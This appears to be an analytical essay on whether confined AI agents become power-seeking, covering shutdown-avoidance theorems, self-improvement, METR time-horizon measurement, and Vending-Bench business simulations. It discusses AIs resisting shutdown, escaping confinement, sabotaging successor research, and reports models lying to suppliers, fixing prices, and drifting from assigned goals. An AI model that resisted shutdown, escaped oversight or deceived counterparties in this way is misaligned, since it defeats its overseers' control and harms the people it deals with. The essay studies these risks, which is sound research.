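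Their result about shutdown covers many more environments, but only for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent tends not to stay in any one state forever, so it tends to avoid shutdown, which it could never leave. The theorems also assume that the agent can observe the whole state of the world, that it acts optimally, and that its reward depends only on its current state.

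The assumption about average reward matters most for a confined AI. Over an unlimited future, a temporary loss doesn't change the average reward, so the 12 coins wouldn't count. The shutdown theorem therefore leaves out the losses that Carlsmith emphasises, at least when they are temporary. If γ is 0 instead, the agent cares only about its next state. Turner and colleagues note that, with independent random rewards, their example agent is then equally likely to prefer a room with more options or one with fewer. They leave the choices of an agent with γ just below 1 to future work.

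They conjecture, but don't prove, that agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

One common objection was that real agents are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli answer it by showing that the counting argument holds for any retargetable decision procedure, meaning one that can be redirected from one set of outcomes to another by changing its settings. If every setting that leads to death corresponds to n different settings that lead to survival, with no overlaps, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. This applies even to a procedure that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1, but not to one that chooses death whatever its settings are.

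Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful training methods will be more retargetable, because people want to direct an AI to many different tasks. This seems plausible, and it removes a serious limitation of the earlier work. But the result still relies on counting possible settings, and people don't choose settings at random.

### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised these theorems in two papers. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that agents likely to seek some power may not seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, he says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that fears of an AI catastrophe assume that AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity. In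 his view, the theorems don't show this, because they are mainly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad is right about that, but a confined AI can become more ambitious without threatening humanity. If the collector begins to resist shutdown, or takes over a second computer to run more searches for coins, it has already changed in a way its developer needs to know about. A theorem about avoiding shutdown is therefore more relevant here than he allows, provided its assumptions hold.

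Another of his objections is that the danger might be easy to remove. Suppose a developer replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among freely but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either developers can use this to lure dangerous agents into Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see little difference between these states, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will choose.

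A defender of the theorems could answer that Thorstad's agent must choose permanently between Dreamland and the other rooms. An AI that stays out of Dreamland can usually still enter it later, so staying out keeps open every option in Dreamland as well as those outside it. If the agent doesn't mind the delay, staying out is then never the worse choice. This answer supports the prediction but not the counting method behind it, because the count still depends on how finely someone divides the world into states, and an agent may not care about most of the divisions.

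Thorstad's most serious objection is that we learn little about an agent's actual goals by shuffling them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would greatly increase the number of shuffles that favour crime. Neither change makes it more likely that he could have become a criminal. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) similarly objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design an AI, although we want to know what will happen given those people's choices.

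Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The counting argument also has some force where training leaves a goal undetermined. The collector learns in training to prefer coins to bare floor, so we learn nothing by shuffling those two values. But if it never had to choose between shutting down and carrying on, training may not have settled which it prefers. Counting the possibilities is then a starting point, though a weak one, because what the collector learned about coins will probably influence how it treats shutdown.

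Thorstad thinks advanced models will learn better values than the theorems suggest. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds. In a 2024 paper, he adds that the theorems treat agents as wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to see why they shouldn't.

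The refusal is good evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do with real opportunities. After safety training, Anthropic's cheating model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. An AI can also understand a moral reason without acting on it, as people do. Thorstad acknowledges that someone could argue that future AIs will lack moral motivation, but he fairly insists that they have to make that argument.

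### When power is worth a risk

Tarsney defends a more limited version of the claim about power, without assuming that an agent collects rewards step by step. His agent faces a series of choices and chance events that lead to a final outcome, and maximises the expected value of that outcome. Its goal is random, meaning it is no more likely to favour one outcome than another.

Under Tarsney's simplest definition, an agent has more power in one position than in another if it could bring about everything it could from the other position, with the same probabilities, and something else as well. He proves that an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If a position expands the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, almost every such agent strictly prefers it and will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

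The proof guarantees only that the AI will accept some risk, and how much depends on its goal. The collector that wants at least one coin might accept a one-in-a-million risk to gain more power, while the one that values every coin equally might accept a 99% risk. Only the second is dangerous in practice, though the theorem holds for both.

Most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what agents with random goals will choose. His proof compares two kinds of control over ten possible outcomes. An agent could either rule one out and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise one to a 25% chance and leave the others at about 8% each.

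An agent that is easy to please might give nine outcomes a value of 1 and a tenth a value of 0. Ruling out the bad outcome gives the agent an expected value of 1, while making one of the good ones more likely gives it about 0.92. An agent that is hard to please might give one outcome a value of 1 and the other nine a value of 0. Making the good outcome more likely gives this agent an expected value of 0.25, while ruling out a bad one gives it about 0.11. So the two agents would choose different kinds of power, and we can't predict an agent's choice without knowing how easy it is to please.

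Tarsney thinks the prediction is much more reliable when an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Most agents would find such power tempting unless they already had very good prospects or would lose a great deal by trying. If advanced AIs live among many others of similar strength, seeking power will usually be risky and will rule out some attractive options, such as a quiet life.

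This partly answers Thorstad, since it shows that power can be worth some sacrifice to a wide range of agents. But it doesn't show that real AIs resemble agents with random goals, and Tarsney says he hasn't argued that they do. An AI might also simply dislike seeking power. Tarsney replies that, if we know nothing about its preferences, it is just as likely to be attracted to power. But developers know something about the preferences they trained, so this reply has less force for a model they trained not to seek power.

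Ranking options may be less of a problem when an AI is choosing whether to leave confinement than in most choices. If the collector could leave its rooms and return freely, it would keep everything it had inside and gain whatever it could do outside, which is the simple case that Tarsney's theorems cover. But an escape attempt may get it shut down or retrained. Reducing that risk makes leaving more attractive for almost any goal that could use the outside world, so a security flaw can make an AI seem more ambitious even if the AI hasn't changed.

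An AI can gain power without people losing any. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering pizza are so deferential that each could get any toppings by asking. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. An AI that wants coins people also want is competing with them, but one that wants an unused corner of its own simulation may not be.

### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

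The collector could improve its odds by making itself more capable. Bostrom counts self-improvement among the convergent values, but Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. An AI that builds a better version of itself faces the same problem as the people who built it, because the new version may want something else.

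He imagines that people train an AI to make paperclips, but it comes to value bending metal into their shape. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient and comes to value casting. It does better by the original reward, but its maker now has a powerful rival for metal. Copying the reward exactly doesn't prevent this, because neither AI values quite what the reward measures.

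Salib thinks that seeing this danger is easier than improving an AI, and that improving an AI is easier than making sure it keeps the right goals. If AIs acquire these abilities in that order, they will recognise the danger before they can improve themselves and will hold off until they know how to pass on their goals. He predicts that progress will level off for a while at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any say, though he admits that people may push on regardless.

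He also considers ways around the problem. An AI could make exact copies of itself, but if its goal is "the metal that I bend", each copy would aim to do the bending itself and so compete with the original. It could improve only its hardware, but that would take many steps in the real world, such as building a chip factory, which people could notice and stop. Running much faster might also change its priorities.

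The weakness in Salib's argument is that a risk of losing one's goal may still be worth taking. Suppose self-improvement would raise the impatient collector's odds to 50% after two months, and the improved version would still want coins with probability q. The attempt is then worth 1,250 × q coins. If the collector gives up only 12 coins, it should go ahead as long as q is above about 1%. If it already had 1,000 coins it could keep safely, q would have to be above 80%. Salib's argument is therefore much less reassuring about an AI that has little and wants a great deal than about one that is fairly satisfied with what it has.

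The value of q needn't be low, either. Carlsmith considers three generations of models, only the last of which can escape. The earliest has reason to help only if the last will share its goal. That could happen because the earliest influences how people train its successors, or without any interference, because similar training may produce similar goals. And an AI that cares only about its current task doesn't care what its successor wants, so it may help people build that successor simply because they asked.

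Even if Salib is right, an AI that fears its successors might not stay modest. He suggests that such AIs could work together to stop people from building more capable ones by corrupting research data, planting bugs and damaging hardware. He sees a possible benefit in this, since it might keep people from creating something they couldn't control. But a confined AI that did this would be acting far outside its confinement to preserve a goal that might be as small as bending metal.

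## Measuring how far ahead the AI can plan

In the example of the 10,000 coins, the collector's chance of success was a given number, and raising it helped turn a modest agent into an ambitious one. A real agent's chance depends largely on whether it can follow a long plan to the end. Researchers can measure that ability more directly than they can measure a goal, at least for some kinds of work. It is harder to tell whether an agent that becomes good at long plans also develops aims of its own.

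### What a long plan requires

Suppose the 10,000 coins are behind a series of locked doors that take months to get through. The collector has to break its aim into parts, such as finding out which key opens which door. It has to predict the effects of its actions, so that it doesn't break a key in the first lock and then need it for the fifth. Weeks later, it has to remember why it left a key in a particular room. When a door won't open, it has to notice and find another way through.

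*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on AI agents and long tasks. It describes models that solve very hard problems in one go but, on jobs lasting hours, lose track of earlier decisions, report half-finished work as done, or drift from the goal.

Some of these failures come from planning too rigidly. A complete plan made at the start is efficient while the world behaves as expected, but it may rely on steps the agent later finds it can't take. An agent can instead reconsider after every action, but this takes more computation, and the agent can lose track of the overall task. One study in the survey compared the two approaches on orderly tasks that involved using tools to work with data. Planning fully and revising only when necessary was as accurate as reconsidering at every step, and the model had to process only a third to a half as much text. Reconsidering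 at every step may still be better in a less predictable world, but Chen and colleagues say nobody has tested this cleanly.

Prediction and memory also limit each other. An agent can plan by imagining the result of each action in turn, but small errors in its predictions build up. Another study in the survey found that certain models could plan only about as far ahead as they could effectively remember.

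A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and it uses information in the middle of that text less reliably than information near either end. Developers therefore add software that summarises earlier work or stores it for later. Summaries tend to omit details that turn out to matter. With stored notes, the agent becomes less reliable as irrelevant notes accumulate, long before the store is full.

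This surrounding software, known as a harness, often limits an agent more than the model does. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, though they regard exactly how much each contributes as an open problem. A developer could therefore lengthen a confined AI's planning horizon considerably just by giving it a file for notes, without changing its goals.

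### How errors compound

In the simplest model of a long plan, an agent takes n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the plan. The plan therefore succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 100-step plan only about 37% of the time.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Steps it completes half the time |
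|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.93% | 93% | 50% | 990 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Raising the success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest feasible plan ten times longer, but it would look like a trivial improvement on a test of single steps. A developer who runs only such tests could easily miss the point at which a long plan becomes worth trying.

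The model is too pessimistic about agents that can correct themselves. Suppose the agent notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes, with no lasting harm. The chance of success becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))^n

If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time (p) and repairs 90% of its mistakes (c), only one step in 1,000 leaves a mistake unrepaired. It then does as well as an agent that is 99.9% reliable and never corrects anything. To have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps, it needs to repair about 93% of its mistakes, even if it still makes them just as often.

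Better recovery from mistakes seems to account for much of the recent progress. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The paper attributes models' growing ability to do long tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use.

In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues looked for simple skills that might predict success on longer work. Agents' scores on a small test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. But the results are preliminary, and the method's predictions for SWE-bench had large error bars.

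An agent can repair only the mistakes it notices. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by checking it without outside evidence. A door that stays shut or a program that crashes provides such evidence. But if the collector writes down the wrong room for a key, it may see no sign of the error for weeks, and every plan that relies on the note will go wrong. Mistakes like this aren't independent, and they can make a long plan less likely to succeed than the per-step figure suggests.

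### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, rather than by counting steps. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

To find it, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so that a few very slow attempts count for less. For some tasks, it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates. It then has the model attempt each task several times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports about eight runs per task for the original measurements, and METR's newer procedure uses six.

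Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. We can write the curve as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, H is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, that chance is one half.

In 2025, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 12 hours. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent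 models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come second-hand from The Information, so they are best treated as approximate.

### What a single number hides

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, was 27 minutes.

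The gap would be smaller if a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Its chance of success would then halve each time the task's length increased by H, and it would complete 80% of tasks about 0.32H long, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. The measured length is less than a third of that.

GPT-5 shows a similar pattern. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's estimates of its horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate would predict 44 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5's horizon was more than twice as long as GPT-5's at 50% reliability but only two minutes longer at 80%. The difference would therefore have been obvious to someone content with an occasional success but hardly noticeable to someone who needed a dependable agent.

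Part of the explanation is that tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for a model. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures were therefore not random, and another attempt would not fix them. Errors in the human completion times probably also flatten the curve by mixing easy and hard tasks at each length.

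For very long tasks, though, the flatter curve gives a higher chance of success than a constant failure rate would. With a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 would complete a 48-hour task about one time in a thousand. Extending METR's curve, with b calculated from the two published horizons, raises the chance to about one in five. That estimate is unreliable because it extends the curve well beyond the tasks METR had, but it shows why a modest 80% time horizon doesn't rule out occasional success on a much longer task.

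An occasional success may be enough for an agent that can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and failures do no harm, 100 independent attempts produce at least one success about 63% of the time. If people shut the agent down after its first failure, its chance of succeeding is only 1%.

METR's tasks usually resemble the more forgiving case. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* repeats METR's own warnings that very few of its tasks punish mistakes, few require careful use of a limited resource, and none involve other agents. An AI trying to escape confinement while people tried to stop it would probably face all three difficulties. METR's time horizon is therefore likely to overstate how far ahead a model could plan and carry out an escape, though nobody can say by how much.

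### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

METR's original tasks took people between 1 second and 16 hours, according to its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails as well as enough that it completes. Once a model completes many of the longest tasks, METR has few failures left from which to estimate that length.

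This was already a problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Its estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and the upper end was about four times the length of the longest original task. Lee points out that we can't tell from such a result whether progress had sped up or the estimate was just noisy. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

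Longer tasks fix the shortage, but paying several people to spend a week on the same problem is expensive, and some of them will fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to see how much errors in the human times matter. METR ignores people's failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and counting those attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

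The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single value on it. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, an important possibility that could change the doubling time as well. Encouragingly, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the new values generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

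Many jobs also produce results that can't be checked automatically. The November update includes some of these jobs, and the models did much worse on them. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

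Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap in data from inside AI companies. He estimates that models complete 80% of real research tasks that last about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview achieves the same success rate at 4 hours. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools.

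The two kinds of figure aren't directly comparable. METR times people who are new to a task, and someone who knows the project well may be up to ten times faster, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a company. Naam argues that this explains only part of the gap, since his comparisons differ by factors of 33 and 41. But he probably goes too far in calling the charts wrong. They measure performance on tidy tasks with clear success criteria, which doesn't show that a model could manage equally long plans of every kind.

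### Why task length isn't time

METR says its time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model with a time horizon of a 40-hour work week could therefore finish a 40-hour task in eight hours if it worked five times as fast as a person. The whole plan could then fit inside one long episode, and even a myopic agent would have a use for such planning.

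METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because different people could work on them independently. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

Some plans last for years but require almost no planning ability. For example, an agent could leave itself a note to check once a year whether a door is still locked. A person could do each check in a minute, so the plan isn't evidence about the agent's time horizon in METR's sense. But the plan works only if the note is preserved and the agent keeps running. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction between the number of steps a task needs and whether a system remembers anything between sessions. A developer worried about long-running plans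 should therefore ask what persists between runs, as well as how hard a task the model can do.

None of this measures how far into the future an AI cares about outcomes. The impatient collector became much more capable but stayed just as impatient.

### Whether long-range planning brings wanting with it

Nate Soares argued in 2023 that planning and wanting aren't as separate as this suggests. He used "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, in which an AI wants an outcome if it produces that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A good chess program wants checkmate in this sense, because it gets there however its opponent plays.

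Soares argued that the world is too unpredictable for anyone to list in advance what a scientist should do after every possible experimental result. An agent that completes a research project therefore has to respond to surprises as they come. If each surprise made it pursue something different, it would seldom finish, so it must keep returning to some target. He concluded that it would be extremely surprising for AIs to succeed at long tasks without wanting more in this sense.

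He added, with less argument, that the agent's target might not be the one its developers chose. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people invented birth control. An agent that has the wrong target and is very good at getting around obstacles may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Soares was using "want" in two senses. Language models could already suggest ways around obstacles when asked to achieve something. But if a person can change what the system pursues by changing the request, that person controls what it wants, whereas the usual arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test an AI's wants.

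Christiano did expect more capable systems to have more worrying goals. He thought a system that earns high reward in many different situations was particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that consistently goes with it. He connected this to general competence rather than long tasks, so he thought developers should worry about models trained on a wide variety of short tasks as well as those trained on long episodes.

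Another participant described how a system might pursue a six-month objective without any part of it wanting the result. A reviewer could rate each hour of the AI's work by how much it seemed to help, and the AI might care only about the rating. Similarly, a manager can get long-term results from an employee who never thinks past the end of the day. In the coin collector's case, the long-term aim might exist only in an instruction that the harness repeats at the start of each run.

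One of Soares's defenders answered that a system which wants whatever people tell it to want still wants something. Whether people can see and control its wants is a separate question, and doing so may become harder as reinforcement learning plays a larger part. This seems a fair reading of Soares's definition, but the defender concedes much of what Christiano cared about. If wanting just means persisting until the task is done, an agent can strongly want to finish a task and still stop when told.

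In a further comment on the dispute, one writer predicted that AIs could do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without being goal-directed across different situations. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025, AIs could write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a randomly chosen novel from a typical American bookstore. He was 85% confident that, if this happened, AIs basically as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it.

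The prediction about novels seems not to have come true on time, though the evidence is thin. In November 2026, thezvi still described AIs as "remarkably bad" at writing in *AI #196*, but that is one blogger's opinion, not a blind comparison. The same post reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous math problem, with a first proof of 17.4 million lines in a language that computers can check. Ease of checking may explain the difference more than length does, since a computer can verify a proof but not whether a novel is good.

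The broader prediction has held up better. Models can now complete software tasks that would take a person days, but they do so because someone assigns the tasks, and they don't need a goal that carries over from one assignment to the next. This counts against a strong reading of Soares's claim, that long tasks require a goal people can't redirect, but is consistent with his behaviourist version, because an agent that spends hours debugging a system does keep returning to a target.

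METR's results can't settle the rest of the argument, because they record whether a model finished its assigned task, not what it would have done if someone had withdrawn the task halfway through. The two sides also didn't agree on what would count as "tool-like". One participant thought that was almost the whole disagreement, and too poorly understood to bet on. Longer runs, such as those in which researchers have had models manage simulated businesses for months, give a model's aims more opportunity to change.

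Persistence could still cause trouble in a confined AI that has only the goal it was given. If the collector's task is to open a door by the end of the day and the key is outside the simulated world, a weak agent gives up, but a more persistent one may look for a way to reach the key.

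## Watching for changes of aim in long simulated runs

A short test gives an agent little time to adopt a new aim or reveal one it already had. So researchers have run agents for months of simulated time, in worlds where the researchers can log every action and restart the same agent from the beginning.

To interpret the log of a long simulated run, researchers need the exact wording of the agent's assignment, since otherwise they can't tell which actions fall outside it. They also need to record which resources the agent seeks, what it does that the assignment didn't call for, and what plans it writes down. Any one of these can mislead. An agent assigned to collect coins may gather forty keys because it has forty doors to open, and an agent may write an ambitious plan but never act on it. The evidence for a larger aim is much stronger if the coin collector writes that it wants the coins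 in the next building, saves the keys that fit only that building, and goes there although its instructions cover only the first building.

### Running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business. They work at Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models manage businesses. Each part of the job is easy, but doing it consistently over a long run is hard. They also wanted to know whether models could acquire capital, which an AI would need in many imagined disasters.

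The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It searches the web for wholesalers and emails them. Another model, GPT-4o, writes their replies using information about the real companies. A second agent stands in for the person who would fill the machine, set the prices and collect the cash. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the variety on offer.

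A run lasts 2,000 messages, or about five to ten hours of real time, but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can store notes and look them up. Its score is its net worth at the end, which includes cash, money still in the machine, and unsold stock at the wholesale price.

Over five runs each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. One person who did the job for five hours finished with $844. No other model averaged as much as $600, and several lost money. Even Sonnet was unreliable. In its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with $476.

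Most of the breakdowns began with a small mistake about deliveries. The model assumed an order had arrived on the morning of the delivery date, but it came later that day. The second agent then reported there was nothing to put in the machine. A person would have checked again in the afternoon, but the models turned to irrelevant actions and rarely recovered. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed it was still paying the $2 fee, and emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku, convinced a supplier had cheated it, sent daily legal threats in which the deadline shrank from 30 days to one second.

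One of these failures could easily be mistaken for ambition in a log of actions. Sonnet began searching for the permits it would need at a new location, tried to get a tax number, and set up meetings about other kinds of business. But in its written reasoning, Sonnet blamed the location for poor sales, when the actual problem was that it hadn't worked out how to stock the machine it had.

Spare resources didn't make GPT-4o mini more ambitious either. When Backlund and Petersson removed its daily fee, it sold no more than before and often just waited for the next day. It was one of the weaker models, so a stronger one might have responded differently.

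A full memory can't be the whole explanation for the models' breakdowns. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up, and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17.

### From breakdowns to profits

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and is scored only on the money in the bank at the end. Suppliers may overcharge or change the terms, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. Some of these difficulties are based on the company's experience with AI agents running real vending machines. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven of these machines, in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. In a version of the benchmark called the Arena, several models run competing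 machines at the same location and can email each other.

Other researchers have built similar tests around online shops and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another such test, rightly points out that a final score reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

On Vending-Bench 2, the best score has risen by about $820 a month. The top models now keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, which the early ones couldn't do. The table gives average balances over five or six solo runs and conduct that Andon Labs reported in solo or Arena runs.

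| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined or proposed price-fixing in every Arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it |
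| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price-fixing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Fixed prices, lied to suppliers and customers |

Misconduct hasn't risen steadily with profit. According to Andon Labs' account in Inc., Claude Opus 4.6 was "highly motivated to win" and exploited a rival in a desperate situation. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later model still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors, and did none of the other things that had worried Andon Labs. Opus 4.8 also earned less than Opus 4.7.

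The next model, Claude Fable 5, went back to the old tactics. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate his prices. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

Claude Opus 5 then competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Inc. Russia reports that Sol persuaded the others not to sell drinks below $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. When Opus matched that price, Sol complained to the management and demanded a penalty. Across all the runs, Opus broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus recognised that price-fixing might break American competition law, but later moved towards it anyway. Opus paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs.

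The newest scores in the table come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 24 September. Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about thirty times and rejected it every time. But it told one new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas when it was really paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes.

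Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up. That rules out most honest mistakes. The company's claim that earlier GPT models scored well without misconduct is less convincing, given what GPT-5.6 Sol did with its minimum price.

### A larger aim or a better salesman

The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 tell the model that its primary goal is to maximise its profits and bank balance over the year, and that nothing else will affect its evaluation. No amount of money completes this goal, so a model that bargains harder may still be pursuing it, with more skill or fewer scruples. The invented soda price saved money, so the assigned goal is enough to explain it.

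A model that lies to get a discount is more ambitious than GPT-6 Astra in what it is willing to do to reach its goal, even if the goal is the same. Astra earned the most without such lies, so a high score doesn't require them. The differences between models probably come more from how their developers trained them than from ability alone.

Misconduct also has few consequences in the simulation. The models could complain to management, which, according to Inc. Russia, accepted complaints but never intervened. Andon Labs' researchers acknowledged that the test yields anecdotes more than a firm basis for comparing models, and that the models recognized the setting as a simulation. A model might therefore lie to a simulated supplier much as a poker player bluffs. Petersson doesn't think this excuses the lying, because people can usually tell a game from real life and nobody has established that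 current models can.

Opus 5 came closest to pursuing a larger aim when it went beyond the business it was supposed to run. It became a wholesaler, offered its rivals discounts if they charged the prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. It also planned to install a second machine, although the test provided only one. All of this could have been meant to raise its year-end balance, but the second machine is worth recording separately because it would have expanded what the agent controlled as well as its income.

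A model's purchases near the end of the year offer a way to check its aim. Stock still unsold at the end adds nothing to the score, so a model pursuing only that score should stop buying things that can't pay for themselves in time. Ordering a second machine in the last week would suggest either a mistake or an aim that extends past the deadline. The original Vending-Bench was less suitable for this check because it counted unsold stock toward the score.

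### Pressing an agent to change its goal

A vending agent has only one assigned goal, so it is hard to observe it switching to another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, designed a stock-trading simulation with two conflicting goals. The agent manages the investments of a fictional firm, and its assigned goal might be to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Every quarter it receives new prices and decides what to buy and sell. Some stocks serve the assigned goal, and the others serve a competing one, such as profit.

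The researchers then pressure the agent to change its goal, but never directly order it to. Investors write to complain about poor returns, news articles praise more profitable rivals, and colleagues ask distracting technical questions. Once the agent gives in, more articles congratulate it.

They measured drift by comparing each run with a baseline run that had no pressure:

drift by action = aligned share in the baseline − aligned share under pressure

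The aligned share is the fraction of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that serve its assigned goal. If it falls from 80% to 60%, the drift score is 0.2. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a rise in the aligned share counts as 0. Arike and colleagues averaged the score over 20 runs.

The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With plain instructions, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The stronger models weren't always steadier. In the profit version, Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, while Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Drift fell significantly for every model when the instructions added that the assigned goal was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one completely.

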